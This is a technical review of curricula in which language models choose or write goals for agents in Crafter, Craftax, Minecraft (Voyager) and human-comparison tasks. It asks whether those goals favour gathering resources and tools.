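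corrected rate = (agent's rate − random rate) / (1 − random rate)

The random rate is how often an agent that presses buttons at random succeeds. The program keeps a running average of the corrected rate, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, and a second, slower average of the first one. Learning progress is the gap between the two:

LP = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|, with f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

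The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 5% to 10% counts about 25 times as much as a rise from 85% to 90%. Because the formula ignores the direction of the change, a skill the agent is forgetting also returns to training.

Learning progress alone can favour dull goals. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can still improve at collecting two, then three, then four, so each new amount counts as an opportunity to learn. The language model marks such goals as dull. The program first labels the goal with the highest success rate as interesting. It then prompts the language model to identify which remaining goals are dull, given that the agent already does this one well. The program repeats these steps with the most successful unlabelled goal until every goal has a label. If "collect wood" comes first, the model marks collecting 2 to 10 pieces as dull, and the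 next interesting goal might be to place a table.

The probability of drawing a goal is proportional to its learning-progress weight, multiplied by 1 if the goal is interesting or by 0.001 if it is dull.

### The test in Crafter

Zhang and colleagues built a pool of goals designed to be difficult for simpler methods. They began with 15 of Crafter's 22 achievements, leaving out most of the survival ones, and labelled these interesting. They then added 90 repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of coal or making three stone swords, and 1,023 goals at which the agent always fails.

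| Part of the pool | Goals | Share of uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 15 | 1.3% |
| Dull repeats | 90 | 8.0% |
| Impossible | 1,023 | 90.7% |

OMNI trained agents for 100 million steps, with ten runs for each method, and counted a goal as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| Method | Learned, of the 105 possible goals | Learned, of the 15 interesting goals | Average success on the 15 |
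|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Nine in ten uniform draws went to impossible goals, so their poor result is little evidence of how uniform draws from a sensible list would perform. Comparing OMNI with learning progress alone is more informative, because both avoid the impossible goals and the difference between them therefore comes from the language model's judgement.

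It is less clear that this judgement reflects a human-like sense of what is interesting. The Crafter tests used GPT-3, with three worked examples in its prompt. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces as uninteresting and everything else as interesting. The researchers had in effect shown GPT-3 the rule they wanted it to follow. OMNI performed about as well as a version in which the researchers wrote the labels by hand, which confirms that GPT-3 applied the rule correctly.

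In a further test, Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a much simpler program that groups goals by the similarity of their descriptions. It did as well as GPT-3 when repeats were the only dull goals. GPT-3 did clearly better only after they added combined goals such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The grouping program tended to treat these as new, even though the agent could already do both parts.

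### Does marking repeats as dull reduce hoarding?

If a language model labels "more of the same" as dull, it should remove goals of collecting large stocks of materials, so that new tools make up a larger share of the goals that remain. The table checks this using the published lists. It sorts the 105 possible goals by the same rule as the earlier lists and compares the whole set with the 15 that remain if the model labels every repeat as dull.

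| | All 105 goals | The 15 interesting goals |
|---|---|---|
| Resource goals | 50 (48%) | 5 (33%) |
| Capability goals | 40 (38%) | 8 (53%) |
| End-use goals | 15 (14%) | 2 (13%) |
| Goals that need a wooden pickaxe | 75 (71%) | 11 (73%) |
| Goals for which an iron pickaxe matters | 15 (14%) | 2 (13%) |

The prediction holds. Of the 105 goals, 45 (43%) require two or more of a material. If every goal showed the same learning progress, the filter would reduce these goals' share of draws to about 0.3%. Capability goals become more common than resource goals.

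But the combined share of resource and capability goals hardly changes, from 86% to 87%. The researchers changed this share more when they chose the pool, raising it from 64% in Crafter's original list to 87% by dropping the survival achievements.

The filter also barely changes the share of goals that depend on a pickaxe, even though it shifts about 86% of the probability from some goals to others. Each dull repeat needs much the same tools as the goal it repeats, so the filter removes goals that need a tool and goals that don't in similar proportions. But requests to make an iron pickaxe rise from 4.8% to 6.7% of the goals, and requests for diamonds fall from 9.5% to 6.7%, so the iron pickaxe gains direct value and, other things being equal, loses instrumental value.

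These shares are calculated as if learning progress were equal on every goal, which is never quite true. The agent makes most of its progress on wood and simple tools early in training, and on iron later.

Agents given fewer hoarding goals also weren't worse at hoarding. OMNI's agents learned about 68 of the 90 repeats, compared with about 46 for learning progress alone, although OMNI's agents hardly ever practised them. Agents need materials to make tools, and an iron pickaxe requires several kinds. Removing a resource from the list of goals therefore does little to stop an agent from learning to gather it, as long as other goals require it.

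Zhang and colleagues came close to running the direct test this field lacks. They trained copies of the same goal-conditioned agent on three different goal distributions, and each copy had its own value network. They compared the copies' success rates but did not compare the values their networks assigned to a state where the agent has a pickaxe.

### From choosing goals to writing worlds

Zhang and colleagues combined proposing goals with reweighting them in a simulated kitchen. A newer model, GPT-4, proposed goals based on what the agent could and couldn't do, and the agent's learning progress then determined how often it practised each one. In their printed example, GPT-4 suggests slicing a potato, picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. Only picking up the knife could count as a capability goal. Agents trained this way learned 13 tasks to a success rate of 60%, compared with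 2 when the program added random tasks and used learning progress, and none with uniform draws.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets language models write the environment as well as the goal. It keeps an archive of tasks that earlier agents learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, shows a language model the most similar tasks in the archive, and asks for a new one that is interesting and not too hard. A language model then turns the description into a program that defines the objects, the reward and the test for success. Next, a language model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the task is discarded if it isn't different enough. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, starting from the skills of an agent that succeeded at a similar task.

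The agents controlled a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2, which could drive, turn and jump. To show the variety of tasks, Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 rounds without training any agents and published 14 of the results in full. They sort as follows:

| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a ball into a goal or onto a target | 6 | robot soccer, kicking a ball through moving gates |
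| Fetching, delivering, cleaning or serving | 6 | clearing a building site, waiting on tables, search and rescue |
| Moving or dodging | 2 | jumping over gaps, dodgeball |

All 14 are end-use goals. The closest to a resource goal is finding a football in a field and bringing it back, but the robot has no use for the ball afterwards. The researchers picked the examples to be spread out, so the counts don't show how common each kind was. Still, the same idea of interestingness leaves a distribution with 87% resource and capability goals in Crafter, and none of these examples is either kind. Crafter has an inventory to fill and a sequence of tools to make, while the robot starts each task with nothing and has nowhere to keep what it finds.

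Some rewards do include points for means to the goal. For the building site, the language model wrote a program that gives 1 point for each piece of debris the robot picks up, 10 for each piece it puts in the right bin and 100 for finishing. The program rewards each piece only once, so the robot can't get more points by picking up the same brick repeatedly. With 15 pieces of debris, at most 15 of the 265 available points come from picking things up. The check is also crude, since touching a piece counts as picking it up.

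Faldor and colleagues found that the system covered a wider range of tasks with the judgements of interestingness than without them, which supports the claim that such judgements increase variety. The result can't show whether the judgements make an agent value power-like states, because the system trains a separate specialist for each task and no single network has to estimate values across many goals.

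In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, language models write variations of Craftax itself as intermediate steps. Agents trained this way scored 17% higher on average than the strongest alternative and had some success in late-game fights where earlier methods had none. Because such a curriculum changes the world, it can change the value of a tool even if the goals stay the same.

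### Weighting goals by what they help an agent learn

A language model can also help to estimate learning progress. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven and colleagues trained a language-model agent to predict its own progress on a goal from its experience with related goals. Their method was the only one in their comparison that enabled the agent to fully master a large and changing set of goals. It reweights goals by how learnable they are, regardless of whether they are interesting or useful.

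Pappalardo and colleagues instead consider how training on one goal may help the agent learn others, a benefit that learning progress on the first goal alone doesn't measure. Before training starts, they give a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a description of Craftax, the learner and the goals. For every ordered pair of goals, the model judges whether getting better at the first would improve the agent's performance on the second or make later practice on it more productive. They repeat this five times with the goals in different orders. The strength of the link from goal s to goal t, written C(s, t), is the fraction of repetitions in which the model included that link.

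The links form a graph, from which the program calculates each goal's *downstream potential*:

D(m) = Σ w(t) · max [κ^|p| · Π C(s, u)]

The sum covers every other goal t reachable from goal m in at most two links, and w(t) is the importance the designers give to t. For each t, the program finds the strongest path p from m to t. A path's strength is the product of its links, multiplied by κ = 0.3 for each link, so that indirect benefits count for less. The program ignores links into goals that the agent already achieves at least 90% of the time.

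Suppose that all goals have an importance of 1 and that the wooden pickaxe has links of strength 1 to collecting stone and to making a stone pickaxe. The stone pickaxe has a link of strength 0.8 to collecting iron. The wooden pickaxe then has a downstream potential of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.8 ≈ 0.67. Once the agent has mastered the stone pickaxe, the link to it and the path through it to iron disappear, and the potential falls to 0.3.

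The main score for choosing goals multiplies learning progress by the sum of a goal's own importance and its potential, after scaling:

S(m) = √|LP(m)| · [w(m) + D(m)]

This score therefore gives a goal with a high potential extra practice only if the agent's performance on it is changing. The score determines 80% of the draws. Another 10% are uniform, and the remaining 10% go to goals with low success rates that the language model judges the agent ready to attempt, based on the other goals the agent has mastered.

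### Results for one goal and for many

Pappalardo and colleagues first treated a single target as the only goal that mattered and used the other goals as practice. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents trained with the full method reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, held 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods reached a similar level, but the full method did so sooner. At the end of training, agents that had practised only the target did not succeed at any of the four.

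The comparison is somewhat unfair to learning progress alone, which has no way to favour one practice goal over another when only the target matters. The researchers therefore tried giving half the importance to the other goals, but learning progress alone still failed completely on wood and the furnace. They also shuffled the names of the goals in the graph, which should have made the language model's advice useless, yet some of the benefit remained. In the successful runs for the dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled graphs happened to give a substantial potential to an important prerequisite. The results vary a lot between runs, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

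When all 256 goals were equally important, the full method learned somewhat faster than learning progress alone, but both finished at a similar level, with the full method's average success at about 13%. The gain was larger for an agent that could reuse its own skills. While pursuing one goal, this agent could act for 32 steps as if it were pursuing another, provided it already succeeded at the other at least a third of the time. Its average success was 31.3% with the full method and 25.5% with learning progress alone.

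The paper gives examples of goals with high potential but doesn't rank goals overall. Which goals have high potential depends on the target. For the furnace, an important one is obtaining a wooden pickaxe, which is a capability goal. For the dungeon, it is approaching the ladder, which is only a position. When the target was 64 pieces of wood, the agent practised collecting smaller amounts.

OMNI would treat most of those smaller amounts as dull. The two methods treat such goals in opposite ways because they ask the language model different questions. Holding 32 pieces of wood is hardly a new skill for an agent that can collect one, but it is good practice for collecting 64. Whether a language model favours hoarding therefore depends partly on what the designers ask it to judge.

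A preference for stepping stones need not favour tools either. The sorting rule classes 56 of the 256 goals (22%) as resource goals, 37 (14%) as capability goals and 163 (64%) as end-use goals. The set includes separate goals to see, stand next to, damage and defeat each of 19 creatures. Learning to find a troll plausibly helps with the other three troll goals, so "see a troll" could have downstream potential without giving the agent anything to keep.

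### Useful for learning and useful for acting

Downstream potential seems to closely resemble instrumental credit. Both add up the benefits for other goals and shrink with distance. But instrumental credit measures distance in steps through the game, with a discount factor such as 0.99, while downstream potential measures it in links between skills. An agent that finds a diamond pickaxe in a chest is in a much better position to act but has learned almost nothing. If an agent practises holding 32 pieces of wood, the episode ends as soon as it succeeds, so it loses the wood and keeps only the skill.

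Pappalardo and colleagues make this distinction in their prompt. They tell the language model that changes to the world within an episode are temporary, and that it should count as learning only what the agent retains. They also warn that a harder goal can help with an easier one, so the links need not follow the order of the tool chain.

How useful a goal is for learning also depends on the learner. Zhang and colleagues added goals that differed only in wording, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms uninteresting, but the agent had no knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase separately. When the researchers explained this in the prompt, GPT-3 changed its answers, even though the value of holding wood in the game was the same. The number of goals learned rose from 307 to 393 out of 630.

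The two kinds of usefulness can still coincide in the small world with the tool, the three products and the armchair. Suppose that learning to get the tool helps in learning to make each product, with links of strength 1, and that learning progress is equal for every goal. The tool goal then has a downstream potential of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the others have none. Under Pappalardo and colleagues' scaling, ignoring the draws reserved for exploration, the tool goal's share rises from 20% to 32% and each other goal's share falls to 17%.

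| Goal distribution | Direct credit of the tool | Instrumental credit of the tool | Contrast with the armchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Weighted by downstream potential | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Extra requests for the tool raise the contrast, as they do in the tool-heavy distribution. Here the tool's instrumental credit also falls, because the agent practises making the products less often.

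This effect may be temporary. As the agent masters the tool, its learning progress on that goal drops to zero and the curriculum moves on to the products. In the experiment with 64 pieces of wood, practice similarly shifted to the target once the agent could reliably collect smaller amounts. The goal distribution can therefore put less weight on means to other goals at the end of training than at the start, and an average over the whole run would hide this change.

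Practice on a stepping stone more directly affects how the agent acts when it can call on its own skills. If it calls on its pickaxe skill while trying to place a furnace, it stays in the same world and keeps any pickaxe it makes, but it is rewarded only for placing the furnace. Any value it learns to give the pickaxe in such episodes is therefore instrumental, even though it learned the skill by practising making a pickaxe as a goal.

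## Voyager: a curriculum written by a language model in Minecraft

The system in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) plays Minecraft, and OpenAI's GPT-4 writes every task itself, one at a time. GPT-4 therefore has more freedom than the language model in OMNI, which chose among goals that the designers had supplied.

Voyager has three parts. The first, the *automatic curriculum*, prompts GPT-4 for the next task. In the second, GPT-4 writes a short program for the task, using ready-made commands such as mining a block or crafting an item. Voyager runs the program and returns any error messages to GPT-4, which revises it. Under a separate prompt, GPT-4 also checks whether the task succeeded and suggests corrections if it didn't. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. The third part, the *skill library*, stores every program that worked. For each new task, Voyager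 retrieves the five most relevant programs for GPT-4 to build on.

### One round of task proposal

Before proposing each task, GPT-4 receives a written description of the player's situation. The description lists the player's inventory with quantities, equipment, position, and health and hunger (each out of 20), along with any chests the player has seen, nearby blocks and creatures, the landscape, and the time of day. It also lists the tasks the player has completed and those that were too hard. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds questions and answers about the game.

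*Building Foundation Agents with Internet Knowledge and Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026), the lead author's doctoral thesis, shows five rounds in which GPT-4 proposes a task. In one, the player has a furnace, a stone pickaxe, seven planks, a crafting table, four pieces of raw iron and one piece of coal. GPT-4 reasons that the player can smelt the iron into ingots for better tools and armour, then returns the task "Smelt 4 raw iron." In another, the player is starving and pigs are nearby, so GPT-4 proposes killing one.

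GPT-4 gets this information in stages. Until the player has completed seven tasks, the description of the pack includes only logs, planks, sticks, dirt, coal, crafting tables, furnaces, pickaxes, swords and axes. Health, hunger and the time of day appear only after fifteen tasks, so the early prompts include many details about the player's tools and materials but don't show whether the player needs to eat.

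### The instructions in the prompt

The prompt gives the player's ultimate goal as to "discover as many diverse things as possible", to accomplish as many diverse tasks as possible and to "become the best Minecraft player in the world". On its own, this could lead to a flower garden as easily as to a diamond sword. Several of the other instructions point towards tools and materials:

- The player should look for rare resources and use better materials to upgrade equipment and tools.
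- Tasks should specify what to collect, craft or kill, in short phrases that begin with words such as "mine", "craft", "smelt", "kill", "cook" or "equip".
- The player should repeat a task only if necessary, for example to collect more resources for a harder one.
- GPT-4 should not propose building a shelter, and should avoid all placing, building, planting and trading tasks.

The sample answer in the prompt is to obtain a wood log. The prompt for GPT-3.5 contains twelve example questions. Seven are about tools or ores, such as the benefits of a stone pickaxe over a wooden one, and only one is about food.

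Wang and colleagues ruled out building because GPT-4 received only text and couldn't check whether a wall was standing, and because they wanted the player to explore instead of staying in one place. This restriction also removed many of the end-use goals that people have in Minecraft.

### Sorting the printed tasks

The paper's figures, text and sample programs mention 25 different tasks, counting tasks that differ only in quantity as one. The table sorts them by what their wording guarantees, as with the earlier lists.

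| Kind | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | 9 (36%) | obtain logs, planks, sticks, coal, smelted iron, diamond, deepslate, a bucket of water, fish |
| Capability | 11 (44%) | make a crafting table, furnace, wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, wooden and iron axes, stone shovel, stone sword, shield, spyglass |
| End-use | 5 (20%) | cook steak, kill a zombie, pig, cow and sheep |

Resource and capability goals make up 80% of this sample, compared with 64% of Crafter's achievements. But the sample is small, and the researchers picked the tasks to illustrate how the system works. The share is 60% in the five rounds that Wang shows. It is 67% in a co-author's lecture slides, Xie (2023), *VOYAGER*, which illustrate twelve tasks ranging from obtaining a wood log to defeating an Enderman, a dangerous creature. The skill libraries from earlier runs in the code repository, MineDojo's *Voyager*,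 would allow a better count, though they leave out the tasks that failed.

The self-check makes the end-use goals more like resource goals. When the task was to kill three sheep, GPT-4 judged that the player had killed only two because the inventory held two pieces of wool and six of mutton. It also accepts rotten flesh as proof that the player killed a zombie. Wang and colleagues report that the check sometimes failed because GPT-4 didn't recognise spider string as evidence that the player had beaten a spider. So the player usually needs to have an item in the inventory to pass, even when the task is to win a fight. Having more than the task requires still counts as success, whereas extra items can cause failure on the Craftax lists.

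### What the player collected

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for up to 160 prompting iterations each, and compared it with other ways of using a language model as an agent, including AutoGPT, which splits a large goal into smaller ones. The table shows the average number of iterations each method took to make its first tool of each material.

| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
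|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run only) |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

Two other methods, ReAct and Reflexion, never made a tool. Voyager apparently doesn't need its skill library of stored programs to make iron tools, since it made them in all three runs without it. The comparison with AutoGPT is less certain than it looks in the table, because the reported results include iron tools for all three AutoGPT runs, but the published list of items for one run contains no tools.

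Voyager found 63 different items per run on average, about 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT. The researchers told AutoGPT and the other methods to explore the world and get as many items as possible, which is a more direct request for possessions than anything in Voyager's main goal. Evidently, telling an agent to gather items is not enough without suitable intermediate tasks.

The item lists are less selective than the printed tasks because they cover everything the player obtained. Each Voyager run produced 17 tools, weapons and pieces of armour, counting a clock, a boat and a spyglass as tools. All three runs ended with an iron pickaxe, an iron sword, a shield and a full set of iron armour. A player may pick up some items, such as dirt, by accident, but is unlikely to acquire a full set of armour without trying.

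Some of the tools had little use. Every run produced at least one hoe, even though Minecraft players use hoes mainly to prepare soil for planting and the prompt excludes planting tasks. If an agent were trained on such a list, the hoe would get direct credit from tasks whose goal is a hoe, but almost no instrumental credit. Asking for as many different things as possible can therefore produce capability goals that are not steps towards anything else.

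The researchers also tested Voyager in a fresh world, starting with an empty inventory, on four new tasks: obtaining a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager completed all four in every attempt. Three are capability goals and one is a resource goal, so the researchers also favoured possessions when they measured success.

### Random and hand-written curricula

Wang and colleagues replaced the automatic curriculum with a random one, and the number of items the player discovered fell by 93%. They drew the random tasks from 101 items that Voyager had already obtained, so every random task except a few cooked foods was a resource or capability goal. The experiment therefore doesn't provide the comparison between a language model's goals and uniformly drawn goals that the wider question needs.

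The uniform distribution in this experiment thus had an even larger share of possession goals than GPT-4's printed proposals, but probably a smaller share of capability goals. Of the 105 different items in the three published lists, 26 (25%) are tools, weapons, armour, a crafting table or a furnace. If the 101 items were similar, about a quarter of the random tasks were capability goals, compared with 44% of GPT-4's printed proposals.

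Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the order of the tasks. A new player told to make a clock has no gold or redstone, and no pickaxe to mine them. The result shows that GPT-4 is good at choosing tasks the player is ready for, but not what would happen if it proposed equally manageable tasks but fewer that involved making tools.

The hand-written curriculum has ten steps. The player collects wood, makes a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mines stone, makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace, mines and smelts iron, makes an iron pickaxe and mines a diamond. Five of these are resource goals, five are capability goals and none are end-use goals. This list leans more toward resources and capabilities than the language model's because people wrote it with a single aim, getting a diamond, and every step toward that aim produces a material or a tool.

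This curriculum also led to fewer discoveries than GPT-4's. The researchers explain that it doesn't take into account the player's current situation. It also stops at the first diamond, so it was unlikely to produce a wide variety of items.

### The prompt, the game and the model's knowledge

Voyager's tendency to favour materials and tools could come from the prompt, from Minecraft itself or from what GPT-4 knows about how people play. The experiments don't separate these influences, but some of the details give evidence about them.

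The game would create much of the lean even under a neutral prompt, because anyone who wants to see many different things in Minecraft soon needs a pickaxe. Roughly half of the 105 items normally require one, since players make them from stone, ore or metal, or need a furnace to produce them. Similarly, about half of the achievements in Crafter involve making or using a wooden pickaxe.

GPT-4's knowledge of the game clearly matters too. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents discover tools, notes that Voyager doesn't need to learn from experience that zombies drop rotten flesh, because GPT-4 learned this in training. The same knowledge lets GPT-4 propose a stone pickaxe as soon as the player has a wooden one and some stone. ELLM's language model, by contrast, never suggested a wooden pickaxe in Crafter.

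GPT-4 occasionally asked for a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. These tasks can't have come from the game's rules. GPT-4 seems to have extended the familiar pattern in which each metal gives a new set of equipment. But the prompt included an instruction to upgrade equipment using better materials, so these two examples can't show that GPT-4 would have followed the pattern without that instruction.

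The lack of buildings in the printed tasks is easier to explain, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to propose any. People who play Minecraft spend a great deal of time on houses, castles and sculptures, and GPT-4 presumably had that information. Voyager could also construct a house and a portal to another dimension when people looked at the results and gave feedback, or broke the project into small steps.

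Later systems that reuse the prompt provide little independent evidence about language models. *Odyssey* (2024), another Minecraft agent, repeats word for word Voyager's sentence about the player's ultimate goal. If its tasks also lean towards tools, the shared wording could be the reason.

### VoyagerVision

Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, changed the curriculum prompt to focus on building. They write that the original prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond, and attribute this to the lack of vision. Their version uses a newer model, GPT-4o, and gives it screenshots of the player's view. The player's stated goal is now to build a wide variety of things and be the world's best Minecraft builder. They removed the ban on building and the advice to seek rare resources and upgrade tools, and replaced the sample task of obtaining a log with one of making a pole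 of planks three blocks high.

They introduced these changes in stages, which makes the experiment more useful than comparing only the old and new systems. They first used GPT-4o with almost the original prompts, then added screenshots, and finally rewrote the prompts to encourage building.

| Version | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 |
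| GPT-4o | 11 | 19 | 25 (two of three runs) |
| GPT-4o with screenshots | 9 | 19 | 27 (two of three runs) |

With the new model and screenshots but the old goal, the player still progressed to iron tools, but it took more prompting iterations. After Smyth and Suglia rewrote the prompts, the player completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 prompting iterations, over twelve runs. It succeeded at 39% of the building tasks it attempted.

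The instruction therefore has a large influence on which goals a language model proposes. Exactly how large is unknown, because Smyth and Suglia don't report what share of the proposals were for building. They also changed the prompts for proposing tasks, writing programs and checking success together, and the old prompt for proposing tasks had forbidden building. A more informative test would remove both the ban on building and the advice about tools, without encouraging building.

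Smyth and Suglia found that the player still gathered resources, but now mainly to build with. They wrote a resource goal of their own into the prompt, which requires at least 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding before any building task. In the version that kept the old goal, they also added an instruction to make a crafting table early, because the player can't craft tools without one.

Building tasks probably make an iron pickaxe less important, however. Smyth and Suglia tested the system separately on a pole, a wall, a staircase, a pyramid and a portal. The first four need only wood, which a player can collect by hand. The portal needs obsidian, which players normally mine with a diamond pickaxe, and the system completed it once in ten attempts. The structures in the open-ended runs were about as simple as these. If a goal distribution were made up of those structures, tools beyond a crafting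 table could have little instrumental value even if the goals required a lot of gathering.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the 2026 system that writes variations of Craftax, instead instructs its language model to design tasks that help an agent solve the full game. The agent earns rewards for every achievement in every task, and the model's goals determine only when a task ends. If those goals favoured tools, they would therefore change which situations the agent practises in, but not which achievements earn a reward.

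### Programs instead of values

Unlike that agent, Voyager has no reward or value function, and its designers never update GPT-4's weights. During a run, it learns only by storing programs and recording which tasks it completed or failed. Voyager is therefore evidence about the goals a language model proposes under a particular prompt, but it can't show whether practising those goals makes an agent value tools.

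The programs record which tools a task needs. The program for mining deepslate, a hard kind of stone, starts by equipping an iron pickaxe, and the one for catching fish makes a fishing rod if the player doesn't have one. But each program covers only its own task, and the skill library contains no general estimate of how valuable any tool is to own. The fishing program, for example, works the same way whether or not the player has an iron pickaxe.

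## Human and language-model goals outside crafting games

Testing whether people and language models favour resources outside crafting games too requires settings that don't reward gathering. Two experiments compare human and language-model goals in such settings. Developers have also published large sets of tasks that language models wrote for agents that use websites, handle customer requests or control robots.

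### Passing the time in a room

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 176 people to imagine passing the time in a room using ordinary objects, such as pens and chairs. Each person invented at least three tasks and wrote down the objects, the set-up, the goal and a scoring rule for each. Some participants chose from a list of 32 objects. Others had 25, because the researchers had removed seven entertaining ones, such as dice and a basketball. Each list also included either another person or a mannequin.

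OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same exercise in two versions, once with only the instructions and once with a participant's psychological profile as well, which included questionnaire scores for personal values and thinking style. The people produced 575 tasks, and GPT-4o produced 568 without profiles and 575 with them. The researchers used a program to group all 1,718 tasks by meaning.

| | People | GPT-4o, instructions only | GPT-4o with profiles |
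|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Tasks involving music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Tasks for several players, when another person was present | 58% | 29% | 24% |

The program found three broad themes: physical activities and sports, relaxation and household activities, and mental and artistic activities. With profiles, 74% of GPT-4o's tasks were mental or artistic. The people's tasks were more evenly spread across the themes.

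None of the three themes is about acquiring anything. They may include some capability goals, since learning a tune, which builds a skill, would count as music just as playing one would. But if people or GPT-4o had a strong urge to gather resources whatever the situation, we would expect more signs of it here.

However, the instruction to pass the time makes this a weak test. The objects are already in the room, nobody will take them away, and the participants have nothing to prepare for. People asked how they would survive a year alone in the same building would presumably mention a lot of food and tools. The result counts against a bias towards resources in all circumstances, but not against one that appears when resources are useful.

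Having company in the room is something like a power-like state. If every task for several players needs the other person, company matters for 58% of people's goals and 24% to 29% of GPT-4o's. If company also helps equally with each such task, the difference in value between having company and being alone is at least twice as large under the human goal distribution as under GPT-4o's. Both shares are higher than a uniform draw would give, since a task that used three objects picked at random from the list would include the other person only 9% to 12% of the time.

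Giving GPT-4o the profiles didn't make its tasks more sociable. In blind ratings, 75 people found the tasks it wrote with profiles more fun and more novel than the human ones, but also more mentally demanding and less physical. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings teaches language models to offer entertaining ideas instead of routine ones like resting or cleaning. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4o was the only model in it.

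The goals people give also depend heavily on the question they are asked. In the BEHAVIOR-1K survey about household robots, people mainly wanted help with tedious jobs. When Lu and colleagues asked people to amuse themselves, participants proposed pillow fights and guessing games. Few goals in either list involve acquiring things, but the two lists would make quite different objects look useful.

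### Choosing which potion to make

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models choose among a fixed set of goals. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 175 students played an alchemy game (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*).

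The game has six potions, each with a fixed secret recipe. The player picks a potion, adds two or four ingredients one at a time, and finds out only whether the whole sequence was right. After 12 practice attempts with assigned potions, the player freely chooses a potion for each of 144 attempts, then takes a surprise test on all six. Nobody received money or extra course credit for getting recipes right.

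Some recipes help with others:

- Two simple potions take two basic ingredients each.
- Two potions take four basic ingredients. The recipe for one is the two simple recipes in a row, while the other is unrelated to them.
- Two potions are mixtures of other potions. One mixes the two simple potions, and the other mixes two potions that the player can't choose as goals.

Learning the simple recipes therefore helps with two further goals, though players aren't told which ones. The potions used as ingredients are always on the shelf, so a player who makes a simple potion gains only knowledge, not a supply of it. This makes the simple potions useful for learning, as some practice goals in Craftax are.

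People chose each simple potion about 15% of the time, slightly less than the 17% expected from a uniform draw. They chose the four-ingredient potion that reuses the simple recipes less often (18%) than the unrelated one (21%). They chose the two mixtures 15% and 16% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People may still have used the connections between recipes despite these shares. They needed about 17 attempts to learn the four-ingredient recipe that reuses the simple ones, compared with 22 for the unrelated one. Many players worked on one potion until they solved it and then moved on, so potions that were quicker to solve took up fewer of their choices, even if they were useful stepping stones.

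Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and ran each of five language models through it 50 times. They measured how evenly each player spread its choices by the entropy of the goal distribution:

H = −Σ p(g) · ln p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of free choices that went to goal g. Entropy is 0 if a player always picks the same potion and ln 6 (about 1.79) if the player picks all six equally often. The table gives averages for each group and the values uniform draws would produce.

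| Player | Entropy | Same potion as last time | Two-ingredient potions | Success in free choice | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 1.79 | 17% | 67% | – | – |
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 61% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 62% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 63% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 88% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
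| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 62% | 7% | 16% |

People's choices of potion were fairly close to uniform over the whole session, although they often stayed with one potion for several attempts. GPT-5, Qwen3 and Claude mostly settled on a single potion. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept using it. In the test, it usually got about one potion in six right, as we would expect from a player who knows one recipe.

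Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its choices and picked two-ingredient potions about as often as people did, though its choices were somewhat less varied. Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on results of psychology experiments, changed potions more often than people and learned little.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 clearly preferred easier goals. Molinaro and colleagues say the same of Claude, but its choices probably reflect list order, since its favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs. That potion needed two ingredients in some versions of the game and four in others, so always favouring it could produce the average of 62% without any preference for easy goals.

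The researchers tried several changes to the set-up. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's entropy to 1.70 and Qwen3's to 0.73, but lowered GPT-5's to 0.04. GPT-5's choices barely changed when the researchers asked it to act as a student in a psychology study, or when they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words. GPT-5.4, a newer model, played the original game through a web browser, as people had. Its entropy was 0.30, and 93% of its choices were two-ingredient potions.

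### Concentrating on one goal

The published measures for the models count ingredients and repetitions, not whether a recipe helps with other potions, so the low entropy of most models does not mean that they concentrated on capabilities. A model that makes a simple potion 140 times has chosen one that could help make other potions but has never used it for that.

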